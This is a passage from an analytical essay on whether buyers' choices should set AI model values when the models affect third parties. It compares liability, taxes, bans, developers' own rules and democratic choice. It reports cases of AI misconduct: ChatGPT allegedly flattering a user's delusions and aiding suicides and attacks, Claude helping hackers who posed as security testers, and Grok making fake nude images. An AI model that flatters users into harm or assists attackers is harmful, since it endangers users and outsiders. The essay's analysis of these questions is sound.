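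However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It leaves purely financial losses, such as savings lost to fraud, to national law, along with discrimination and invasions of privacy. A woman shown in a fake nude picture could claim only if the picture made her ill. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. It does not treat information as a product, so we can expect developers to argue that a harmful answer is information and that the model itself has no defect.

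### Lawsuits by people who were not users

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court on 11 December, and his estate sued in federal court on 29 December, according to Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*. His estate alleges that ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy and that his mother's printer was watching him. If this is true, the sycophancy that many users enjoy contributed to the death of someone else.

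OpenAI asked the federal judge to throw out the son's case because of the mother's case. The judge refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that ChatGPT might have caused one death without causing the other, but he did not decide whether it had caused either. The Adams case is now part of a group of about a dozen in San Francisco. The plaintiffs' lawyers described eight of the grouped cases in a motion. In four of those eight, the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT aided or encouraged a user's suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

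The largest set of claims by outsiders followed a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. An 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at the local school, then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning" eight months earlier, according to a complaint quoted in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The company closed the account but didn't tell the police, and she opened another. Seven families sued in April, and 30 people who had been at the school sued in September. They accuse OpenAI of failing to warn the authorities and of aiding the attack. The September plaintiffs also allege that staff responsible for public relations overruled the safety team, which OpenAI denies.

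No court has yet ruled on the substance of these claims, and the parties are still arguing about where they should be heard. OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the first seven cases, saying they belonged in British Columbia. The province's government then filed its own suit in California. In November it argued that the case must stay there because the chat logs and OpenAI's internal records are in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026). OpenAI has also gone to court in British Columbia to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the attacker's conversations (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Victims can hardly prove causation without such records, which OpenAI holds.

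Not warning the police was also the company's decision, so a model with different values would not have changed it. A ruling that developers must report dangerous users would protect outsiders but somewhat reduce users' privacy, and it would give developers no reason to change what their models say. The accusation that ChatGPT aided the attack concerns model values more directly.

Lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died, raise that question more sharply. One victim's family alleges that ChatGPT advised the accused man on weapons and on when the campus would be busiest. OpenAI replied that it had given factual answers that anyone could find on the internet (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*), a version of the argument that the wrongdoer would have managed anyway. In October the company also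 argued that a chatbot isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One widow has responded that the constitutional protection of speech does not shield OpenAI. In late November the company asked the court to dismiss the amended complaints too.

A social media case suggests how plaintiffs might get round the free-speech defence. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and the judge upheld the verdict in June 2026. The judge distinguished liability for a product's design from liability for its content. Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction will be hard to apply to chatbots, because a tendency to flatter is part of the model's design but affects people only through what the model writes.

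Private lawsuits could not easily address the damage to public discussion, since each person's share of the harm is tiny. Florida's government has sued OpenAI for creating a "public nuisance", a legal category for harms to the public at large, and for selling a defective product, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. The state also argues that using AI erodes people's thinking. If a court accepts that public nuisance can apply to AI, the government could seek a remedy for harm that no individual can prove, though it would still have to show that the harm exists.

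### Taxes

Pigou's remedy was to tax activities that harm outsiders and pay bounties for those that benefit them. If the government taxed model A at $10 a month, A would be worth $20 to its buyer after tax, and he would choose B, which is worth $27 to him. The tax doesn't have to match the harm exactly. Any tax above $3 would make him switch, so a government that estimated the harm at only $4 would still get the right result. But if A did only $2 of harm a month, a $4 tax would still push buyers to B, for a net loss of $1 a month per buyer.

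A tax works poorly when a model helps users commit crimes, because the harm depends on the user. In the example with a million requests, each answer causes $2 of harm on average, so the textbook tax is $2 per answer. A harmless user who values the answer at $1 would stop asking. The 100 people who mean harm would still pay, because the answer may help them steal $200,000. The government would collect $200 from them, and the victims would still lose $2 million. X's charge for making images with Grok deterred many people, but they stood to gain only amusement.

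A tax works much better for damage to public discussion, because ordinary users cause the damage a little at a time and a tax doesn't require anyone to trace it to a victim. A tax of slightly more than $3 on the agreeable model would get Daniel and everyone else to choose the candid one. It would also avoid the problem with the contract, which is that each person hopes others will sign it. The government could instead pay developers a bounty for candour.

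To set either, a government would have to know how much damage agreeable models do, and so far nobody has measured it. It isn't even certain that their overall effect is harmful. Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary chatbots brought people's decisions closer together, so a tax on every model that flatters its users might discourage something useful. Officials would also need a test for candour, and developers would train their models to pass it. I think a tax on politically slanted models would be a mistake even if someone had measured the damage to elections, because the governing party would help decide which models counted as slanted. A tax also can't reach an open-weight model that someone runs at home.

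### Prohibitions

Lawmakers can prohibit something without anyone putting a price on the harm. They only need to be confident that it does more harm than good in nearly every case, and to describe it clearly enough for developers to recognise it.

Fake nudes meet both conditions, as the requests to Grok showed. In July 2026 the EU brought into force amendments to its digital laws that ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review. Since the ban applies to every supplier that serves the European market, a careful developer no longer loses customers there to a careless one. The law therefore raises the standard that the least careful companies must meet, at least among those that regulators can find and fine. It does much less to stop anonymous websites abroad or people who alter open models on their own computers.

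A question about a fatal dose fails the first condition, because a ban on answering it would burden thousands of nurses to obstruct one poisoner, who could look for the answer elsewhere. Lawmakers can still forbid poisoning, as they do now, and can require developers to block help that could have extreme consequences, such as instructions for growing a pathogen.

Harm to public discussion is even harder to describe in a statute. Legislators can prohibit specific kinds of falsehood, such as libel or fraudulent advertising, but they can't usefully prohibit chatbots from agreeing too much or giving similar answers to millions of people. Elections offer a few clear targets. A law could require chatbots to send anyone who asks about registration deadlines to the official source, which would prevent many of the mistakes that Innovating for the Public Good found. But a ban on persuading voters would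 also stop chatbots from helping the woman with her case for rent control, and in the United States the courts would very probably strike it down.

### Limits that developers set for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents tell the models to consider people other than the user. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, so that neither users nor the businesses that build on a model can override the most basic rules. In the 2025 editions, those rules forbid help with grave harms such as terrorism, child abuse and weapons capable of mass killing. Below that level, much depends on the user's apparent purpose. In an example from the first edition, the model should tell a shopkeeper about shoplifting methods so that he can watch for them, but should not help a user who wants to steal, although the information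 is much the same.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, but leaves more to the model's judgement. It asks Claude to weigh a harm's likelihood, severity and reversibility, how many people it would affect, and whether they consented. It suggests imagining that a thousand different people had sent the same message and choosing the best response policy for all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm. This resembles the inequality comparing p × u × H with the value of an answer to harmless users. The constitution also asks Claude to remain honest and considerate towards the other side when it negotiates for someone, as the bargaining agents Krier imagines would need to.

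OpenAI's document forbids political manipulation aimed at particular people or groups but allows persuasive political writing for a general audience. Hackenburg and colleagues found that facts and evidence persuade people far more than tailoring does, so OpenAI's rule still allows the more effective technique. Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on contested questions by default, though a business may request one-sided material for uses such as debate practice.

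A developer that writes its own rules has a great advantage over a court or a legislature because it can see how people use its model and can change the model within days. But the model may not follow the rules, as when Claude helped hackers who claimed to be testing security. The developer can also rewrite the rules whenever it likes.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 shows how competition can affect such promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will respond as its models become more dangerous, Anthropic had committed to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition makes sense by Anthropic's own reasoning, since a lone pause protects few people if an equally capable rival carries on, but it also means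 that the promise doesn't apply when competition is strongest.

At the end of the same month, however, Anthropic gave up its defence contract rather than relax its limits on how the military could use Claude, so commercial pressure doesn't weaken every limit. Anthropic may have kept these limits because its refusal was public and easy to understand, and attracted customers who approved of it. A pause would have put the company behind its competitors in every market at once, and few customers would have noticed any benefit. If so, the limits most likely to survive are those that buyers can see and admire, which may not be the ones that protect outsiders best.

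Neither episode shows whether competition makes models refuse less often in everyday use, because one concerned development and the other a contract. Researchers could test this by sending the same harmful and borderline requests to each developer's successive models and checking whether the models refuse less often after a more permissive rival gains customers.

Published limits may also make the other remedies more effective. Florida accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and a developer that breaks its own published rules gives plaintiffs in such cases more evidence. However, that legal risk might lead a cautious lawyer to advise the company to promise less.

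The table compares how the five remedies deal with the three kinds of effect.

| Remedy | Help with harming others | Public discussion | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bargaining | Fails. Victims don't know in advance who will harm them, and wrongdoers could demand payment to stop. | Fails. Each person gains by leaving others to sign or pay. | Unsuitable. Richer people would buy more influence. |
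| Liability | Works where victims can trace the harm and the developer can pay. Weak for anonymous fraud and for catastrophes. | Weak. No individual can prove a loss, and the public nuisance claim is untested. | Weak. Nobody can show which votes a model changed. |
| Taxes | Weak. Harmless users drop out before criminals do. | Suitable in principle, but nobody has measured the damage. | Dangerous. The governing party could influence what counts as slant. |
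| Prohibitions | Strong where the request reveals the harm, as with fake nudes. Weak against open models. | Narrow. Can cover specific falsehoods such as libel. | Useful for information about how to vote, but not for honest persuasion. |
| Developers' own limits | Useful for the newest abilities, until another supplier offers the same help. | Can make a model more candid if users don't mind too much. | Can restrain an assistant, but campaigns can use other models. |

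## Whether the objection defeats the case or limits it

The available remedies work well against fake nudes and badly against flattery or political slant. A defender of buyer choice can say that the law should forbid the harms it can define and leave the rest to buyers. If so, the objection about third parties only limits the case for buyer choice, because buyers still decide whatever the rules don't cover. The objection would defeat the case if little were left for buyers to decide.

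### The argument for defeat

A critic who wants to defeat the case needs four premises.

1. Buyers' choices have authority over model values because those who choose bear the consequences.
2. Model values pervasively affect people who did not choose them.
3. These effects are not *separable*. No rule can remove them and still leave buyers free to choose among the remaining model values.
4. Some other way of choosing model values would weigh these effects better.

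The argument fails if any premise is false. For example, if a rule could remove the harmful effects, buyers could safely choose among whatever the rule allowed. If every other method treated outsiders even worse, buyer choice might still be the best available. A premise can also be true of one disposition and false of another, so the argument may succeed for flattery and fail for help with fraud.

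### Liberty and property

Some defenders of buyer choice never claimed that its authority comes from buyers bearing the consequences. Hutt defended it as a form of liberty. A follower of Nozick could add that the developer owns its model and the buyer owns his money, so they have a right to trade without showing that anyone else benefits, and would keep that right even if the trade were shown to reduce total welfare.

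But harm to others also limits liberty and property. Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that owning a knife doesn't entitle him to leave it in your chest, and Mill set much the same limit. By the same reasoning, owning Grok didn't entitle xAI to publish fake nudes of strangers.

A defence based on rights and one based on welfare lead to different conclusions when a harm is small and spread over many people. Daniel's agreeable model slightly lowers the quality of public discussion for ten million others, but it is hard to argue that he violates anyone's rights, since nobody has a right to well-informed neighbours. A believer in strong property rights can accept that everyone would be $7 a month better off under a rule against such models, and still deny that anyone may impose it. This position is consistent, but anyone who takes it must give up the claim that the market serves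 people well. Someone who doesn't already share Nozick's view of rights has little reason to accept the loss.

Rights also give little guidance about risk. When a model answers a question about growing bacteria, usually no one can know whether someone will die as a result. A rule against any chance of violating a right would forbid driving, but a rule against only actual violations would let a developer run any risk until a disaster happened. Nozick thought that society could prohibit some risky acts if it compensated the people it restricted. To decide which ones, even a defender who starts from rights has to compare the chance and size of the harm with the value of the act, as in the calculation about borderline requests.

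The critic's premise is also too strong. People have authority over many decisions that affect others. A man who takes a job in another city may leave his employer short of staff and his parents lonely, but the decision is still his. More plausibly, a person's authority over a choice shrinks as its effects on others become more serious. This weaker premise suggests that the objection limits the case rather than defeats it. A buyer could choose how his chatbot explains recipes, but not whether it will alter a stranger's photo to show them naked.

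### Comparison with books and cars

The claim that model values *pervasively* affect outsiders could mean that nearly every use of a model affects somebody else. That is true, but it is also true of books and cars. A persuasive book can change how its readers vote, and cars kill more than a million people a year. Societies still let people choose their own books, and their own cars subject to safety standards, licences and compulsory insurance. To defeat the case for buyer choice, the critic has to show that AI models affect outsiders in a way that such arrangements can't handle.

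Models do differ from books in scale. A mistake in a book misleads the people who read it. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 reached users all over the world within days. Critics can also read a book and reply to it, whereas a chatbot gives its answers in private.

Errors that would cancel out among many small sources may not do so among a few large ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 equally popular newspapers, and each leans left or right at random by a typical distance of five points. Most of these leanings offset one another, so the average typically leans by 5/√1,000, or about 0.16 points. If three equally popular chatbots replaced the newspapers, each leaning at random by the same typical distance, the average would typically lean by 5/√3, or about 2.9 points.

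More suppliers would help, but only if they differed from one another. If half the variance in chatbots' leanings came from something they had in common, such as similar training text, the average lean of even 1,000 chatbots would typically be about 3.5 points. Some evidence points to a common leaning. A *Washington Post* analysis, described in 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a left-leaning view 43% of the time, gave both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning view. These figures depend on what the *Post* classed as left-leaning.

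However, scale also makes mistakes easier to find and correct. Korinek and Balwit point out that it is easier to establish whether lending is biased when algorithms make the decisions than it was when individual loan officers made them. A developer that finds a fault in its model can correct it for everybody at once.

The premise is therefore true of some dispositions, such as willingness to help with computer attacks, but unproven for model values in general. The slant researchers measured in ChatGPT's election answers was small, and nobody has measured how much chatbots damage public discussion. Much of what people do with chatbots, such as fixing spreadsheets and planning meals, has little effect on anyone outside their household or office.

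### Broad bounds

The best case for limiting the objection comes from OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). In a section called "Define your AI's values, within broad bounds", it proposes that each user should be able to customise ChatGPT within limits that society defines. OpenAI accepted that the model would then say things that other people, including OpenAI's own staff, strongly disagreed with. It wanted the public, including both ChatGPT's users and other people it affects, to help set the limits and the default behaviour. Third parties would thus have a say in the limits, and users would decide everything within them.

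To decide where the limits should go, Korinek and Balwit propose that AI systems should obey the rankings on which society generally agrees. They don't expect a society to agree on a complete ranking of everything an AI system might do, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no satisfactory method can always produce one from people's separate rankings. But people may agree that A is better than either B or C, even if they can't agree on how B compares with C. Mathematicians call such an incomplete ranking a *partial ordering*. Where people disagree about the best choice, they may still agree that developers and users should be free to make their own.

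Nearly everyone would rank a model that refuses to help a poisoner above one that helps him. People disagree about whether a chatbot should be pious or irreverent, so buyers can decide that for themselves. Korinek and Balwit mention human rights as a familiar arrangement of this kind, because these rights guarantee a few things to everyone and leave ample room for disagreement about the rest.

A limit of this kind can leave buyers with plenty of choice. If a model's values consist of five dispositions, each with three possible settings, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible models. If society forbids one setting for each of two dispositions, buyers can still choose among 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 models. Someone who wants a blunt, irreverent chatbot can still get one when the law forbids models that assist with fraud.

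OpenAI has since tested whether the public can help set the limits. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI then changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. The result supports Korinek and Balwit's expectation that people will agree about many important choices. But although respondents could influence the document, OpenAI ran the survey and decided what to change.

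Korinek and Balwit warn about this kind of arrangement. They imagine a perfect altruist who runs an AI system and tries to give it society's preferences instead of his own. If he misunderstands those preferences, or they change without his noticing, he becomes a dictator. They consider this a significant risk unless a democratic process can correct him.

### Dispositions that affect every answer

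OpenAI's proposal also warns that taking customisation too far risks malicious use and sycophantic models that "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Broad bounds suit malicious use, because lawmakers can list many of the things a model must not do. They suit sycophancy less well, because it can occur on any topic. One of the answers that Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate complains about in its lawsuit concerned a printer, which no lawmaker would have listed as a sensitive topic.

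A developer can't easily make a model candid about elections and flattering about everything else. OpenAI explains in its proposal that reviewers rate a range of example answers, and that its models generalise from those ratings to requests nobody has rated. A habit trained in one kind of conversation may therefore appear in another.

A rule requiring even-handedness only on contested questions raises a further problem, because someone would have to list those questions. A model that gave equal space to the theory that vaccines contain microchips would mislead people, whereas one that gave only the case for rent control would be partisan. Most political questions fall between these examples, and the parties often disagree about which example a given question resembles, so whoever wrote the list would be taking sides. In its proposal, OpenAI calls political biases that survive its training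 "bugs, not features", but engineers can fix such bugs only if they agree on how the model should behave.

A rule requiring candour would therefore have to cover every answer. In the example with 243 models, it would fix one disposition and leave 81 models, so buyers could still choose among tones, religious outlooks and so on. But it would remove the agreeable model that Daniel wanted. So the critic is right that a rule requiring candour can't both remove the effect and preserve the choice.

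The defender's best reply is that people may not want the harmful part of flattery, as the political experiments suggested. If a developer kept the model's warmth and removed its one-sidedness, Daniel might lose only 50 cents' worth of pleasure instead of $3, and the damage to everyone else might largely disappear. A developer that wanted to separate the effect could then do so after all.

Candour is hard to require by law, because inspectors would have to check for it across millions of private conversations. They could test a model with matched prompts, such as requests for speeches praising a Democratic senator and a Republican one, to see whether it helped one party more readily. But a model that praised an honest senator and a corrupt one equally would pass, even though it misled people about the corrupt one. Some effects on outsiders may therefore depend on developers' conscience, even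 if a better model is technically possible and buyers would hardly mind using it.

### What majorities cost

Proof that buyers neglect outsiders doesn't show that anyone else would do better. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out a way to compare the alternatives in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked how many people, n, should have to agree before a group of N acts. Let E(n) be the cost that a person can expect other people's decisions to impose on him. It falls as n rises, and reaches zero when everyone has to agree, because he can then veto whatever would hurt him. Let D(n) be the time and trouble of reaching agreement, which rises with n. The best rule is the one that minimises

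E(n) + D(n)

When buyers choose models separately, each can decide without anyone else's agreement, but each person is exposed to the effects of everyone else's choice. Majority rule requires more people to agree, but it still lets slightly more than half the people make choices that harm the rest.

Suppose six million people want an irreverent chatbot, four million want a pious one, and each values his favourite at $5 a month more than the other. If they buy separately, everyone gets his favourite. If the majority chooses one chatbot for the whole country, four million people lose $5 a month each, or $20 million in total. That averages $2 a month across all ten million users, so the common chatbot would be worth having only if it prevented more than $2 of damage per user each month.

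This calculation counts against voting on a model's whole character, but much less against voting on a narrow question, such as whether chatbots may make fake nudes. Buchanan and Tullock also thought a group should require more than a bare majority for decisions that could badly hurt some members. Their advice resembles Korinek and Balwit's proposal to bind AI systems only where agreement is nearly universal, but Buchanan and Tullock reached it by asking what rule a self-interested person would accept in advance.

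Buchanan and Tullock concluded that an externality alone does not justify collective action, because collective action has external costs of its own. Coase agreed. In a 1988 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), he considers a government that is ignorant, corrupt and open to pressure. He writes that whether it should intervene when it sees an externality depends on the costs in the particular economy. He had evidence for his pessimism. According to Econlib (2013), he edited the *Journal of Law and Economics* from 1964 to 1982, and regulation had not worked in virtually all the cases studied in the journal. Those studies were about older industries, so they give only a general reason for caution about regulating AI.

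Suppose a rule on candour would benefit each user by $7 a month if officials applied it fairly, but would cost each user $12 if they used it to make chatbots favour the governing party. The rule would be worth adopting only if the chance of fair use, p, satisfied

7p > 12(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 12/19, or about 63%. A country with independent courts and regulators might be confident of that. Another country might not, and the same rule would then be a mistake there, even though flattery did just as much damage.

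### Regulating goods and regulating ideas

Coase's *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974) examines an inconsistency in how many people view regulation. They trust the government to regulate food and factories but think it unfit to regulate speech and the press. The usual reasons for regulating a market are externalities, monopoly power, buyers who know less than sellers, and products with a false appeal. Coase argued that if these reasons are good, they apply at least as strongly to ideas as to goods.

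All four grounds for regulation could apply to chatbots. Their answers affect people who don't use them, a few developers lead the market, users can't check much of what they read, and users enjoy flattery even when it is undeserved. Anyone who favours rules for chatbots on these grounds should explain why the same rules shouldn't apply to newspapers. If someone trusts the market for newspapers because governments are biased, they should be equally wary of a government regulating chatbots.

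Coase saw no fundamental difference between the market for goods and the market for ideas. But a government has more at stake in some rules about AI than in others, which is a reason to treat those rules differently. Officials gain nothing when a model helps a fraudster rob a pensioner, so they can judge that harm fairly impartially, but they can gain a great deal from how a model describes their own record. This supports trusting governments to make rules against helping criminals, but not rules about political slant.

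### The order on "woke AI"

The United States has already tried to define political neutrality for AI models. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids them from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

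The order responds to some real failures, such as a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. It is also fairly restrained. It accepts that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, tells officials not to be too prescriptive, and lets developers satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the standing instructions they give a model.

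But the only dogma the order names is DEI, which the president's opponents are more likely to support. Its account of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars study whether these things exist and how much they matter. A model that accurately summarised evidence of systemic racism in hiring might follow the truth-seeking principle, yet an official might think it broke the neutrality principle. A later president could keep nearly all the wording and name a conservative dogma instead.

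*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget's memo on how agencies should apply the order, omits the words "such as DEI" when it restates the principle. It requires agencies to ask for documents about each model and to give their staff a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

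The Pentagon issued its own version in October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that officials can adapt to each purchase. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer.

Critics have attacked these policies from opposite sides. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to draft contract terms from the General Services Administration. According to 商傳媒, it called the standards vague and argued that models can't be perfectly accurate because their answers are probabilistic. Hickok (2026) criticised the budget office's memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms may be right. Vague standards with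 patchy enforcement would leave officials free to pursue the developers they disliked.

In these policies the government acts as a customer, so other customers can in theory ignore its preferences. A developer could add special instructions to the model that federal agencies use and leave everyone else's version alone. But if the developer trained one model for all its customers because that was cheaper, the government's purchase would itself have an external effect, since its preferences would also shape the answers that private users received.

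A government can also care less about outsiders than a developer does. In its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The people the military might watch were third parties, and the seller was trying to protect them from the buyer. The department can fairly reply that elected lawmakers have the right to decide which surveillance is lawful, but that doesn't show that the people under surveillance would be any safer.

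### Consumers and citizens

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the best reason to think that voters might nevertheless do better than buyers. His book *Republic.com* distinguishes *consumer sovereignty* from *political sovereignty*. Under consumer sovereignty, as *consumer / citizen* summarises it, people's preferences are matters of taste that need no public justification, and all that matters is whether people get what they want. Political sovereignty depends on citizens who give one another reasons and may change their minds. Powe's review of the book, *Disease and Cure?*, describes the difference as one between the duties of citizens and the wants of consumers.

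Even a selfish person may have reason to vote for something he wouldn't buy. Daniel buys the agreeable model because his purchase changes only his own model. When he votes, he helps decide whether everyone uses the agreeable model or the candid one, and he is $7 a month better off if everyone uses the candid one. Voting lets him give up his $3 pleasure only if everyone else does too.

But a single vote hardly ever decides the result. If Daniel's vote had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, voting the right way would be worth less than a thousandth of a cent a month to him, so he would have little reason to find out whether agreeable models do any damage. Voters consider the effects on everyone, which buyers ignore, but they may know very little about those effects, whereas buyers know a good deal about how a product suits them.

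Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that purchases and clicks show what someone chose, but not why. When a woman puts her career before her relationships, her choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Someone who can't stop scrolling through a website appears to value it highly. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer doesn't reveal whether the answer taught the user something or merely flattered him.

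Edelman and colleagues also think that preferences are a poor guide to settling disagreements. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, each may have reasons, about truth or human dignity, that the groups could discuss and perhaps reconcile. The rankings alone make the disagreement look like a difference in taste, and a developer that looked only at sales would never discover the reasons behind it.

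Much of this also applies to elections, since a ballot doesn't record the voter's reasons either. Edelman and colleagues note that designers of democratic institutions have also relied on preferences. They want AI systems and institutions to use *thick models of value*, which represent people's reasons and distinguish lasting values from impulses. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical. Someone would also have to decide which of a person's wants were impulses, and would gain some of the power that Hutt wanted to leave with consumers.

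Minorities may have the most to fear from collective choice. *Whose Republic?* (2002), a reply to Sunstein, argues that the internet helps members of minority groups resist pressure to assimilate from mass culture and mass politics. A small religious community can likewise buy or build a chatbot that takes its doctrines seriously, even if most voters would never choose one.

There are ways to protect public discussion besides a vote. In Boston Review, the press critic Jay Rosen agreed that consumer and political sovereignty compete. But he argued that the public sphere can win outside the marketplace when professionals choose to serve it, and when people who don't care about it would lose respect by ignoring it. If AI engineers came to regard a flattering model as shoddy work, they might prevent harm that no statute could define. But they would be unelected, and their idea of good work might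 be biased.

There is probably a better way than buyer choice to keep AI models from helping with serious crimes, because citizens broadly agree about those crimes and officials have no stake in the outcome. It is doubtful that there is a better way to remove political slant. Whether there is a better way to limit flattery depends on how much damage flattery does and who would write the rules.

### People in other countries

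Suppose model A harms only people abroad. A self-interested American buyer chooses A because it is worth $3 a month more to him than B. An American legislature has a similar incentive, because banning A would cost its voters $3 a month each and help only people who can't vote in its elections. Moving the decision from buyers to citizens therefore protects foreigners only if the citizens care about them.

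Foreigners have some influence as customers, in proportion to what they spend. Regulators in large, rich markets such as the European Union can also set rules for any developer that wants to sell there. Poor countries have less spending power and less power to set rules. A national ban also doesn't stop a fraudster abroad from using a model there to write to a pensioner in the country with the ban. Even the government of British Columbia had to sue OpenAI in a California court over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

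One government's rules can also discourage a developer from following another's. The budget office's memo suggests that agencies may ask suppliers about any change they made to a model to comply with a government other than the US federal government. Although this is only a request for information, a developer hoping for federal contracts might hesitate to make a change that would protect people in France or California.

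Korinek and Balwit hope for some global agreement, though they expect larger groups to agree about less. They suggest that nearly everyone would want AI to be safe enough to avoid human extinction, and would want people involved in the most momentous decisions of autonomous weapons. Such an agreement would protect foreigners from the gravest harms, but it would not stop a chatbot from giving Canadians a slanted account of their own election.

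Neither purchases nor national elections give most foreigners a say in the values of a model made in another country. OpenAI's worldwide survey could include people regardless of what they spend or where they vote. But its 1,000 respondents were about one for every eight million people on Earth, and they could not overrule the company.

### Prediction, welfare and authority

The objection doesn't defeat the prediction that buyers will shape model values, since it would matter little if buyers had no such influence. The federal order also supports the prediction, because a very large customer is using its contracts to change how models answer. Laws may narrow the range of values on offer, but buyers can still choose within that range.

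The objection limits the welfare claim, that the result will serve people well, but does not defeat it. If the law removes the serious harms that it can define, customer satisfaction is reasonable evidence about many of the remaining values, such as a chatbot's tone or its religious outlook. It is not good evidence about flattery or political slant, because an agreeable model would sell equally well whether it did $1 or $10 of damage a month to public discussion. To defeat the welfare claim on flattery or slant, a critic would have to show that the damage exceeds the benefit to buyers and that some real institution would reduce it at an acceptable cost. Nobody has shown either so far, so the claim remains unproven but not refuted.

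The objection most weakens the claim to authority, because xAI can't justify its authority to a woman whose picture Grok altered by saying that its customers are free to leave. It would have a better answer if it followed laws that she had some part in making. A developer's authority would then rest partly on its customers' consent and partly on democratic limits that protect everyone else, much as in Krier's image of nested dolls.

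The law leaves gaps where it can't define the harm and where the people affected live abroad. In those cases, a developer makes decisions for people who neither bought its model nor voted on its limits. A defender who starts from property rights will reply that the developer doesn't need their agreement as long as it violates none of their rights. But that argument would justify a monopolist's authority equally well, so it doesn't rely on buyers' freedom to switch.
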